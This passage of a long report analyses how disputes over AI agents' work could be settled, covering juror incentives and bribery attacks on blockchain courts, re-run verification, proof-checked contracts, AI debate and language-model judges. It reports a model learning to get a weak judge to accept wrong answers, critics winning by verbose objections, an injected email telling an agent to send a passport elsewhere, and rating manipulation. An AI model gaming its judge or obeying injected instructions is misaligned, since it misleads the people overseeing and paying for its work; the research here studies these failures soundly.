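(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*.

A lazy juror who always votes for the provider, and so matches the winning answer with probability *t*, earns

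(*t*/*p*)(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*.

If *e* = $20, *p* = 80 percent and *t* = 60 percent, then with the fee and penalty above, careful jurors make $4 a case and lazy ones lose $7. But if providers win 75 percent of disputes, a lazy juror makes $16.25 a case. Careful work would then pay better only if the penalty exceeded about $298. A court with very predictable outcomes therefore needs heavy penalties to keep its jurors reading the evidence.

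The list of possible rulings can also distort the verdict. Kleros picks the option with the most votes. If four of seven jurors want to give Bob more time but split evenly between one week and eight days, the three votes for paying him at once win. Schuh offers another method, in which jurors name a number and the median becomes the verdict. That would suit work that partly succeeds, such as a shop that works on nine phones out of ten. By default, though, jurors are penalized unless their number is within 1 percent of the median. If the median is $900, a juror who said $880 loses as much as one who said zero, so jurors will probably favor round numbers.

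### Larger panels on appeal

Each appeal in Kleros goes to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. Once a panel exceeds a court's size limit, the next appeal goes to the parent court, and further appeals eventually reach the General Court. More people have staked there, which makes it harder to corrupt, but a smaller share of them know anything about web design. The General Court therefore tells jurors who lack the skills for a case to uphold the lower ruling unless they see evidence of an attack. This division of labor is sensible, but a competent briber leaves no evidence, so these jurors would uphold the corrupt ruling.

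Schuh gives the chance that an attacker with a share *q* of the stake fills most of the seats on a panel of *N*:

P = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*.

The table applies this to attackers with 30 percent and 60 percent of the stake. The middle column shows how often the 30 percent attacker wins the vote if honest jurors are right only 70 percent of the time.

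| Jurors | 30% of stake, honest jurors always right | 30% of stake, honest jurors right 70% of the time | 60% of stake, honest jurors always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| 31 | 1.0% | 54.5% | 87.2% |

Appeals are very good at correcting an unlucky draw. The 30 percent holder controls a panel of three more than one time in five, but a panel of 31 only about one time in a hundred. Appeals make things worse when the attacker holds a majority of the stake, because a larger panel reflects the attacker's share more closely.

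The middle column seems closest to agents' work. In that column, each juror has a 70 percent chance of being honest and, if honest, a 70 percent chance of being right, so each vote is correct only 49 percent of the time. Because this is below half, adding jurors slightly helps the attacker. Judging by the maintainers in METR's study, 70 percent accuracy isn't pessimistic for software. The formula also treats errors as independent. As Schuh notes, shared misinformation makes jurors err together, so a doctored video that fools the first three jurors would probably fool most of the 31.

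In one of Kleros's arrangements, both sides of an appeal must deposit the jurors' fees plus an extra stake, and a side that can't raise the money loses by default. Outsiders can fund either side and receive the loser's stake if that side wins. Suppose the client has won the first round and an appeal to seven jurors costs $175. The provider must deposit $475, including a $300 stake, and the client must deposit $275, including a $100 stake. Outsiders who back the client risk $275 to win $300, so they need a 48 percent chance of winning to break even. The provider's backers risk $475 to win $100, so they need an 83 percent chance.

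The imbalance is deliberate, and it lets a client with no money defend a verdict in its favor. It does much less to help a party that the first jury wronged. The provider can still appeal at its own expense if it has the $475. If it won, it would also receive the $1,000 payment, so a 30 percent chance of success is enough to justify the appeal.

### Buying seats and silence

Appeals make bribery more expensive because the briber has to keep winning. A juror who expects to lose wants a bribe of at least $125, to make up for the $25 fee and the $100 penalty. Bribing two jurors on a panel of three therefore costs $250. Schuh calculates that winning all four panels takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors, or $3,750, which is far more than the web shop is worth.

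The calculation assumes that the victim appeals every time. Schuh points out that the attacker can instead pay the victim to let the deadline pass. A client who has lost the first round and doubts it can win the next three might well accept $400 not to appeal.

It may be cheaper to pay jurors not to vote. In Accord, a round counts only if two-thirds of the jurors reveal their votes. Otherwise the contract penalizes the silent jurors and draws a new panel, and after three failed draws it gives no ruling. At about $125 per juror, silencing two jurors in each of three draws costs about $750. Schuh defends this design by arguing that silence can't produce a wrong verdict. But if the escrow refunds the client whenever there is no ruling, a dishonest client can spend $750 to get $1,000 back, so the default rule for a failed vote needs as much care as the vote itself.

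### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

All these prices assume that the briber has to pay. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack, conceived by Andrew Miller, in which the briber usually doesn't. Suppose voters earn $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise, and the correct vote is "not completed". The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "completed", payable only if "not completed" wins. A smart contract can hold the money, so voters have no reason to doubt the promise.

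| | Most others vote "not completed" | Most others vote "completed" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "not completed" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "completed" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "completed" now pays better whatever the others do. If everyone votes for the higher payoff, "completed" wins, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the attacker pays nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker has promised to pay them if it fails. The name comes from the promised payment, which is the usual reward *P* plus a small amount, epsilon.

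Larger penalties raise the sum the attacker must promise. With Kleros's rules and the figures above, a juror whose two colleagues vote honestly earns $25 for voting with them and loses $100 for dissenting, so the promise must exceed $125. The attacker must be able to show it has the money, even if it never spends it.

Appeals further raise the bribe an attacker must promise. If the other two jurors take the bribe and an appeal restores the true verdict, the juror who refused earns $275. To outbid that, the attacker has to promise each juror more than $375. If all three accepted and an appeal then overturned their verdict, it would owe over $1,125, which is more than the shop's price. Buterin found a weakness in this defense. If the attacker is willing to bribe one late round outright, jurors in every earlier round who foresee this have a reason to vote its way too. Bribing a majority of a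 31-juror panel means paying 16 jurors at least $125 each, or at least $2,000 in total. That makes no sense for one web shop but might for a $50,000 job.

Jurors could also make the attacker pay the bribe and still lose. If 51 percent vote truthfully and 49 percent don't, the truthful answer wins and the 49 percent collect the bribe. Buterin considered this defense and rejected it, because each voter would rather be among the 49 percent, and once enough voters switch, the attack succeeds. Lesaege and colleagues still include among their defenses a version in which jurors accept the bribe only with a certain probability. They have also staged a bribery attack of this kind in a pilot project, Doges on Trial.

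*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the plain vote may be somewhat resistant to these attacks, because the client can respond with a promise of its own. If the client promises $11 to everyone who votes "not completed" and loses, voters gain by being in the minority on either side. Whichever party loses the vote has to pay, so the attack is no longer free, but the party with more money may win the verdict.

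UMA's main defense is that voters own the token, which would lose its value if the vote became corrupt. That may not be enough, according to UMA's own analysis, because a single voter hardly affects the result. Each voter therefore compares the bribe with the reward for an honest vote and ignores the damage to the token. When half the voters are honest, the bribe per token has to exceed twice the reward *r* that each token would earn if everyone voted honestly. If *r* is a tenth of a cent, bribing the holders of 10 million tokens costs about $20,000, although buying those tokens would cost $10 million. UMA proposed that holders respond to a bribe by voting to raise the reward. They would have to notice the bribe in time, and the attacker would be paying the same people who vote on the increase.

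Newman reached a related result for blockchain mining in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. A briber can pay small miners less than they stand to lose from a successful attack, because each miner has little effect on whether the attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on others. Spreading tokens among many small holders protects against a takeover by a few, but it may make holders cheaper to bribe.

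*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) concludes that anyone large enough to succeed can still exploit such systems, since a successful attack costs the attacker nothing. The remaining remedy is a fork, which again depends on outsiders being able to see that the verdict was false. Buterin notes that proof of work, the mining system behind Bitcoin, has the same flaw in theory but has survived. Perhaps enough people are honest regardless of the payoff, or attackers doubt that their promises will work.

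### Vote buying behind hidden ballots

Both UMA and Kleros hide votes until the voting ends. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* argues that this makes collusion risky, because nobody can verify how the others are voting. Hiding votes does prevent lazy jurors from copying an early vote, but jurors can still sell their votes. Schuh points out that a juror can show the briber its vote and its random number, and the briber can check both against the published hash. The briber could also wait to pay until the reveal, when every vote becomes public.

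Votes are hard to keep secret forever because, as Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge, paying jurors different amounts for different votes almost inevitably leaves evidence of how they voted. They planned to let jurors replace a hidden vote at any time before the deadline, so that evidence of an early vote would not prove their final vote, and to punish jurors who disclose their votes early. Neither measure stops a briber from paying jurors after the case is over.

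Researchers have built tools that defeat stronger forms of secrecy. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes a "Dark DAO", a scheme for buying votes in organizations governed by token votes. The seller keeps its voting key in a wallet run by a smart contract on the Oasis Sapphire blockchain. The seller can use the key for everything else, but only the Dark DAO can use it to sign the votes it has bought. The buyer no longer needs a receipt, because the seller can't cast those votes any other way. According to *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), Dark DAOs also break MACI, a voting system designed to stop people from proving how they voted.

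*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three working contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, the stakers who confirm its transactions. One pays for votes on a rival version of the ledger. Another pays validators to leave, and the optimal bribe in the paper's model is 9.23 ether per validator, about $34,000. Against a jury, the same tactic would let someone with 30 percent of the stake reach half by paying the holders of 57 percent of the other stake to withdraw. The third contract sells influence over Ethereum's random numbers, and juries are also drawn using random numbers. In 2021 Kleros drew its jurors using the hashes of Ethereum blocks, so a miner could discard an unfavorable draw by giving up the reward for the block.

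These demonstrations show that a briber needs neither trust nor personal contact, because a contract can advertise the bribe, check the vote and pay. AI agents that serve as jurors could compare such offers in every case they judge. The demonstrations used a different kind of vote, however, and don't show that anyone has bribed a jury.

### Judging a code base

Whether these systems suit agents' work depends on how well the voters can judge it. UMA's voters are token holders with no particular training. Kleros's specialized courts rely on jurors to choose the courts that match their skills, and jurors who choose badly lose money only if they disagree with the other jurors. Accord can require a credential from an approved issuer before anyone may stake in a pool, and Schuh gives the example of a pool of licensed dentists. A marketplace could similarly require proof that a juror has worked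 as a software engineer, but a smaller pool takes less money to capture. If 200 engineers stake $500 each, the pool is worth $100,000, and under UMA's original condition it could safely handle fewer than 50 web shops at a time.

A juror who knows more than the others may even be at a disadvantage. Suppose one of three jurors finds that the checkout leaks card numbers and expects the other two to miss it. With the fee and penalty above, voting "not completed" pays better only if the chance of a reversal on appeal exceeds 25 percent. That threshold would be higher without the lone dissenter's windfall, so Kleros's payments help. But a reversal requires the client to appeal and the next seven jurors to find the leak too. If only 40 percent of jurors would notice it, a panel of three gets the case right 35 percent of the time and a panel of 31 only 13 percent.

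The client can improve these odds by describing the fault exactly, because confirming a leak is much easier than discovering one. Jurors will still make some honest mistakes. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal written with Kleros in mind, predicts that honest jurors will reach the losing answer fairly often, and argues that this is acceptable because their gains and losses even out over many cases. A client who orders one web shop doesn't have many cases over which to recover a loss.

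Jurors need to see the evidence, too. UMA says it can verify real-world events only if there is public, credible evidence that voters can check, which rules out most internal software. Accord can handle some private work. The party that files the dispute encrypts the evidence for an operator, who passes it on to the drawn jurors, and they check it against a hash on the ledger. The operator sees all the evidence and could leak or withhold it. The jurors are anonymous and could leak it too. If a case goes through every appeal, as many as 56 strangers will have read the client's code, and some may work for its competitors.

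A vote doesn't settle what the criteria mean, even when everyone can see the evidence. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, although his jacket and trousers were on public view.

Low fees also limit how much time jurors can be expected to spend on a dispute. In Lesaege and colleagues' story, a juror in Nairobi reads the evidence about Alice's website on the bus home. Schuh's worked example pays each of three jurors $5 to decide a dispute over a $2,000 milestone. Penalties can't make up for a low fee, because they only move money between jurors, so the average juror earns $5 however large the penalties are. That pays for a few minutes of attention, enough to watch a recording of a failed checkout. If each juror had to spend $300 testing ten phones, the three fees would have to total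 at least $900, almost the price of the shop.

Jurors can save time by asking a language model to review the code. Since they earn money by agreeing with each other, the safest choice is the model that most other jurors use, even if a less popular one is more accurate. Jurors would then make the same errors, so a panel of 31 might be little better than one run of that model.

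## Tasks that can be re-run or proved

Jurors judge the web shop as a whole, and few of them will read all its code. When the dispute is about a computation, nobody has to read all the code, because the client and the provider can narrow their disagreement to one tiny step that a smart contract can check by itself.

### Forty questions about a trillion steps

Suppose the order includes a program that turns a supplier's price list into prices for the web shop by applying taxes, discounts and exchange rates. The provider runs it and delivers a file of prices. The client runs the same program on the same list and gets a different file. The program takes a trillion steps, far too many for a smart contract to run, because every computer that maintains the ledger would have to repeat them.

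*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed how a referee with little computing power can find out which side is wrong. Each side commits to a hash of its computer's state, meaning everything in memory, after each step. The two runs started from the same state and ended in different ones, so there is a first step at which they differ. In a run of a trillion steps, the referee first asks both sides for the hash after step 500 billion. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, and the referee discards the first half. If they don't match, it discards the second half. It keeps halving what is left in this way until it finds the first step that differs.

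| Rounds | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | about 977 million |
| 20 | about 954,000 |
| 30 | about 931 |
| 40 | 1 |

A program a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds. In the end, both sides agree on the state before a single step, such as the addition of two numbers, and disagree on the state after it. The referee performs the addition and sees who is right.

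A liar can't escape by choosing its hashes cleverly, because the search always ends at a step where it accepted the honest side's starting state but reported a different result. If it stops answering, it loses when its time runs out. Canetti and colleagues could therefore guarantee the correct answer as long as one participant is honest. An attacker with 60 percent of the stake wins most jury votes, but even a thousand liars can't beat one honest participant here because the outcome doesn't depend on a vote.

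*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the procedure assumes an honest participant is watching and has a reason to start a dispute. For agents' jobs, that will usually be the client.

### Ethereum as referee

Truebit, which plants deliberate errors to keep checkers working, uses this search as its "verification game", with an Ethereum smart contract as the referee.

Arbitrum, the largest system of this kind in the sources, is a blockchain that processes transactions away from Ethereum and reports the results to it. Its current protocol, BoLD, went live on Ethereum in February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false result confirmed could steal about $10 billion.

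In the protocol that Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes, a participant posts a bond with a claim about the state that a series of transactions leads to, and anyone who disagrees posts a rival claim. The two sides first find the block, or batch of transactions, where they disagree. They then narrow the dispute to a range of about 8.4 million (2²³) instructions within that block, and finally to one instruction, which Ethereum executes. An honest party has to send at most about 60 transactions.

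Arbitrum's previous protocol admitted only approved participants, and the defender of a correct claim had to face challengers one at a time. Under BoLD, all challenges run in parallel and any honest party can defend a correct claim, so a group of attackers can't exhaust a single defender. Arbitrum still gives a Security Council two days to intervene after a dispute, presumably in case the code is faulty.

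### Two chips, two answers

The search works only if two honest runs always produce the same result. AI models break this condition because they run on graphics chips, which round numbers and add them in different orders. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 0

The second line gives 0 because the format can't represent −65503 and rounds it to −65504. Multiplying the same two short lists gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that repeated runs sometimes differ even on the same hardware. So an honest provider could lose its bond just because the client owns a different chip.

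*Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues at Gensyn (2025), adapts the search to machine learning. In its main example, two companies have trained the same model and obtained different results. The referee compares hashes of the model's saved states to find the first training step where the companies' results differ, then compares hashes within that step to find the first differing operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle this from the model's description and the earlier hashes. Otherwise it recomputes the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

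Hashing a large model after every step would be slow, so the companies save about 20 states at first and re-run only the disputed stretch with more frequent saves. In total, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

To remove the differences between chips, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. A chip can still compute many sums at once, but it must add the numbers within each sum in the same order as every other chip. This makes the work slower:

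| Model | Chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

For the largest model, two providers running it with RepOps together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof needs no second provider, but it takes at least 10,000 times the work of the run. If clients repeat a job only when they are suspicious, the second run is rare, but the provider still has to use RepOps, which is slower, on every job because it couldn't defend an ordinary run later. RepOps also handles only one chip at a time and one number format. If all the providers lie, the referee accepts a wrong answer.

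Newer methods avoid most of the slowdown. Badash and colleagues worked out by experiment how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add, and wrote a program that imitates this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly in every test. The provider can use its chip as usual and only has to disclose which type it is. So far the program covers only matrix multiplication, which is most but not all of the computation in a neural network.

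*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025; presented April 2026) allows honest results to differ slightly. The researchers measured how far the results from four kinds of chip diverge on each operation, and a challenger looks for the first operation where the difference is too large. The method slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3 percent, and a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds. During the dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as an ordinary run takes.

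The weakness is in the last step. A program can check the disputed operation against the largest rounding error that is mathematically possible, but this limit is so loose that up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model succeeded. The measured limits stopped every attack, but a small committee has to apply them, so the result again depends on an honest majority.

All these methods could show that the provider used the model it advertised, which is a process question. They require access to the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would have to let somebody check.

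### Proofs before payment

Re-running settles a dispute after the work is over, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to prevent the breach. The provider's agent works inside the Airlock, a program that holds the escrow and controls every action the agent takes on the outside world. The agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that it respects the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof has any gap. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

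In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's fee of €300 is in escrow. The Airlock allows an action only if the agent proves that in every state *s* the action could lead to,

spent(*s*) ≤ €2,000,

passport recipients(*s*) ⊆ {consulate}, and

rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*.

The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating from a language model. Both parties chose the model and its prompt when they signed. The model gives Belvedere 5 out of 10, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. Hotel Aurora gets 8, and the agent books the first night there for €900. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address,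 and the Airlock blocks that too.

The agent also asks for its fee while the visa is still pending, and gets nothing. Once the records show three booked nights and a granted visa, it proves that the goal is met and receives the €300 without anyone's approval. The client can't block the payment by staying silent, as an evaluator can under ERC-8183. But if the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back, even if the agency did everything right.

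Before anything can be proved, the parties must define which records describe the job, which conditions must always hold, and what counts as the goal. They must decide, for example, whether "booked" means that the hotel sent a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. They also need a model of everything each tool could do, including fees and outside events such as a hotel cancelling. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to require matching dates. Under that contract, the agent could prove that every action was permitted and still deliver a useless trip. Templates could spare clients most of this work for common jobs, though probably not for an unusual web shop.

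The parties also have to trust the Airlock, the proof checker and the outside services. If the payment service charges more than its stated maximum, the proof about the budget is worthless. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer, but they haven't yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough or whether the contracts capture what clients want.

To assess quality, as in the hotel rating, the system uses a number from a language model, which the contract treats as true. A hotel can write its description to get a higher rating, and the proof will still be valid.

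### Narrowing an argument

Most disputes about quality involve arguments rather than a long computation that can be searched. In AI debate, two language models take opposite sides and keep attacking the weakest point in each other's case, until a judge can rule on one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The critic alleges that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function line by line, and the critic picks out a line that calls an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

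In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate and proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes astronomically long. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate that an honest model can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets. A person checking a legal contract would read a few sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. But the honest model must be able to write out a complete argument that a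 person could check in full. For the web shop, that means explaining how and why every piece of the code works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols with a single model, which would suit a client who has no equally capable model to argue its side.

Debaters can save work by explaining only the parts of their argument that their opponent attacks. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into pieces so difficult that the opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has occurred in experiments.

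The 2025 protocol deals with it by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither model can locate an error, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by being obscure.

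This can also defeat good work. Suppose the web shop works only if 20 components all work, and the estimator gives each a 95 percent chance. If faults are independent, the whole shop has a 36 percent chance of working, although each estimate looks reasonable. The provider needs overlapping evidence, such as tests that each cover several components, so that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The theorem guarantees a win for correct arguments only if they are stable in this sense, while incorrect ones lose on average either way. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

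### What debate experiments found

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming and logic problems with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, and a dishonest provider profits when wrong answers are approved. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A marketplace could test for both problems on old jobs with known results before relying on a critic. It could also keep the debate short, because one critique gave nearly all the benefit.

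A critic that is too persuasive causes a different problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Training it to act as a critic as well kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But this worked only when critiques were limited to 150 words or fewer. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A client's agent could probably win a dispute over a good web shop the same way.

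People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. They had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

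The human result is encouraging for debate, but it falls short of the 61 percent accuracy needed to keep cheating unprofitable with a $1,000 payment and $500 bonds. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3 percent, just above that threshold. Disputes over a web shop may be easier to judge, since the judge can look at the shop.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that weak judges can't reliably decide complicated adversarial disputes, and that the two sides should work together to isolate the point where they disagree. This seems sensible when a neutral marketplace runs both models, but a provider who expects to lose $1,000 once the judge sees the real issue has little reason to help find it.

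### The web shop, part by part

Re-running, proof and debate each cover some of the order.

| Part of the order | What a referee can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and cart totals | The calculation, down to one step | Whether the contract named the right tax rule |
| Turning the code into a website | The same process with the same tool versions | Whether the website is any good |
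| Test purchases on ten phones | The test script, on simulated phones and a fixed copy of the shop | How real phones behave |
| The agent's use of a language model | One operation inside the model, if its weights are available | Whether the agent's plan made sense |
| A payment through a live card service | A record of the service's response | Whether the next payment will work |
| "Work on mobile" | Individual claims that a debate has isolated | Whether "mobile" includes tablets |

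Arbitrum can replay a dispute because it has a record of every input. Work done on live websites is harder to re-run, since the sites change. If an agent bought a plane ticket for $412 and the price is now $530, a second run may make different choices, and repeating the purchase would buy another ticket. The parties can record the websites' responses during the first run and re-run the agent against the recording. But if the client claims that a better search would have found a cheaper flight, the recording won't contain the pages that search would have opened.

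A perfect re-run can also reproduce a bad decision. If the agent chose to test the checkout on only one new phone, the re-run repeats that choice and misses the same faults on older phones.

Separating the parts that a program can settle still helps. Suppose the contract assigns $400 of the $1,000 to the price calculations and scripted tests, which are settled by re-running them. Only $600 then depends on a fallible adjudicator. With $500 bonds, the adjudicator needs to be 63 percent accurate, rather than 71 percent, to deter a client from challenging good work and keeping the files. The 68 percent acceptance rate of METR's maintainers would be high enough.

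## AI models as judges

After a program has checked the web shop's price calculations and run its scripted tests, $600 of the payment still depends on somebody's judgement. A juror's fee pays for only a few minutes of attention, whereas a language model can read the whole record of a job quickly and cheaply. An AI judge is therefore attractive as a first tier that decides most disputes and passes the doubtful ones to people.

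### From record to verdict

The judge receives the task, the acceptance criteria, the evidence and a prompt with instructions for deciding. In a dispute about an agent's work, the evidence often includes the trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the agent saw and did. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, contains a simple prompt with instructions to be neutral, look for errors in the trajectory, explain the reasoning, and finish with "true" or "false" in a fixed format that a program can read.

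*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) compared six ways of presenting evidence to five models, using 931 trajectories of agents operating a phone that people had labeled as successes or failures. Elaborate methods rarely beat a plain prompt with a sample of screenshots. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2 percent accurate with up to 16 sharp screenshots and 86.6 percent accurate with up to 192 blurry ones. A client who wants to prove that checkout failed should probably submit a few legible screenshots.

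A designer can run one model several times to average out random variation, or combine several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. The designer can then take a majority vote or weight each model's vote by its reported confidence, in which case one model at 0.95 outweighs two at 0.45 each.

### Agreement with UMA

Wen and colleagues tested whether models with web search could reproduce the final results of 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They told each model to use only information from before UMA's decision, asked it three times, and took the majority answer.

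| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. The market on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit drew over $200 million in trading, and the final "no" caused a backlash. A model that answered "yes" would count as wrong, though many traders thought "yes" was correct. If UMA's results were correct 90 percent of the time, a model that agreed with 89.6 percent of them could be right anywhere from 79.6 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on how many of UMA's mistakes it shared.

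Some of the cases may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues describe the typical history as proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved. On Polymarket, a first dispute only opens a new round, so a market with this history was settled by a second proposal that nobody challenged. If the only problem with the first answer was that it came too early, a model that searched the news a day later would have had little trouble finding the right one.

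Wen and colleagues also tested whether four models could predict disputes from the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, sorting 57 percent correctly, where guessing would get 50. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules matters little. GPT-4o's score casts some doubt on this, because it was right only 40 percent of the time. Reversing its answers would have given 60 percent, better than any of the models, so the wording apparently contains a signal that the models misread. A client could still ask a model to look for vague criteria in an order, but a clean report would not be a reliable sign that there will be no dispute.

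### Why three models are little better than one

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models, none of them among today's best, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events. The reference answers were firmer because Kalshi's staff settle its markets against sources named in advance. For each question, all three models received the same packet of up to ten web sources.

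| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Weighted voting got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. If the models' errors had been independent, three models that are each right 82 percent of the time would have produced a correct majority with a probability of

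0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91.

They fell short because they tended to fail on the same questions. Kota measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between two models' errors, where 0 means that one model's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. Llama was wrong on 19 percent of all questions, but on 77 percent of those that DeepSeek got wrong.

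If the three models' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about seven questions, but this happened on 114. No method of counting votes can produce the right answer when every vote is wrong, so even a perfect rule for weighing these three models would have reached only 90.4 percent accuracy.

Larger panels face the same limit. When *n* votes have an average correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

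*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. At *r* = 0.6, three models are worth 1.4 independent ones, 31 are worth 1.6, and no number is worth more than 1.7.

Some of the shared errors came from the shared evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Another question asked whether the S&P 500 stock index had passed a certain level. The sources contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't. Models that searched separately might have made more varied mistakes. In a dispute over a web shop, though, every judge would read the same file, and adding judges won't help if the recording of the failed checkout is missing from it.

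The last row of the table is weak evidence against debate, because the gap in accuracy already existed before the models debated. Kota let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, and attributes the drop to confident but wrong arguments. The debate version got about 80 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote, but the models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. When all three models agreed in their first answers, they were right 80.2 percent of the time in the debate version and 88.3 percent in the version without debate. Something other than persuasion must have differed between the two versions, so the trials of critics described in the previous section are better evidence on debate.

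### When to call a person

Voting barely improved the verdicts, but disagreement among the models was a good warning that a verdict might be wrong. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% (415) |
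| Two against one | 56.5% (46) | 58.2% (165) |

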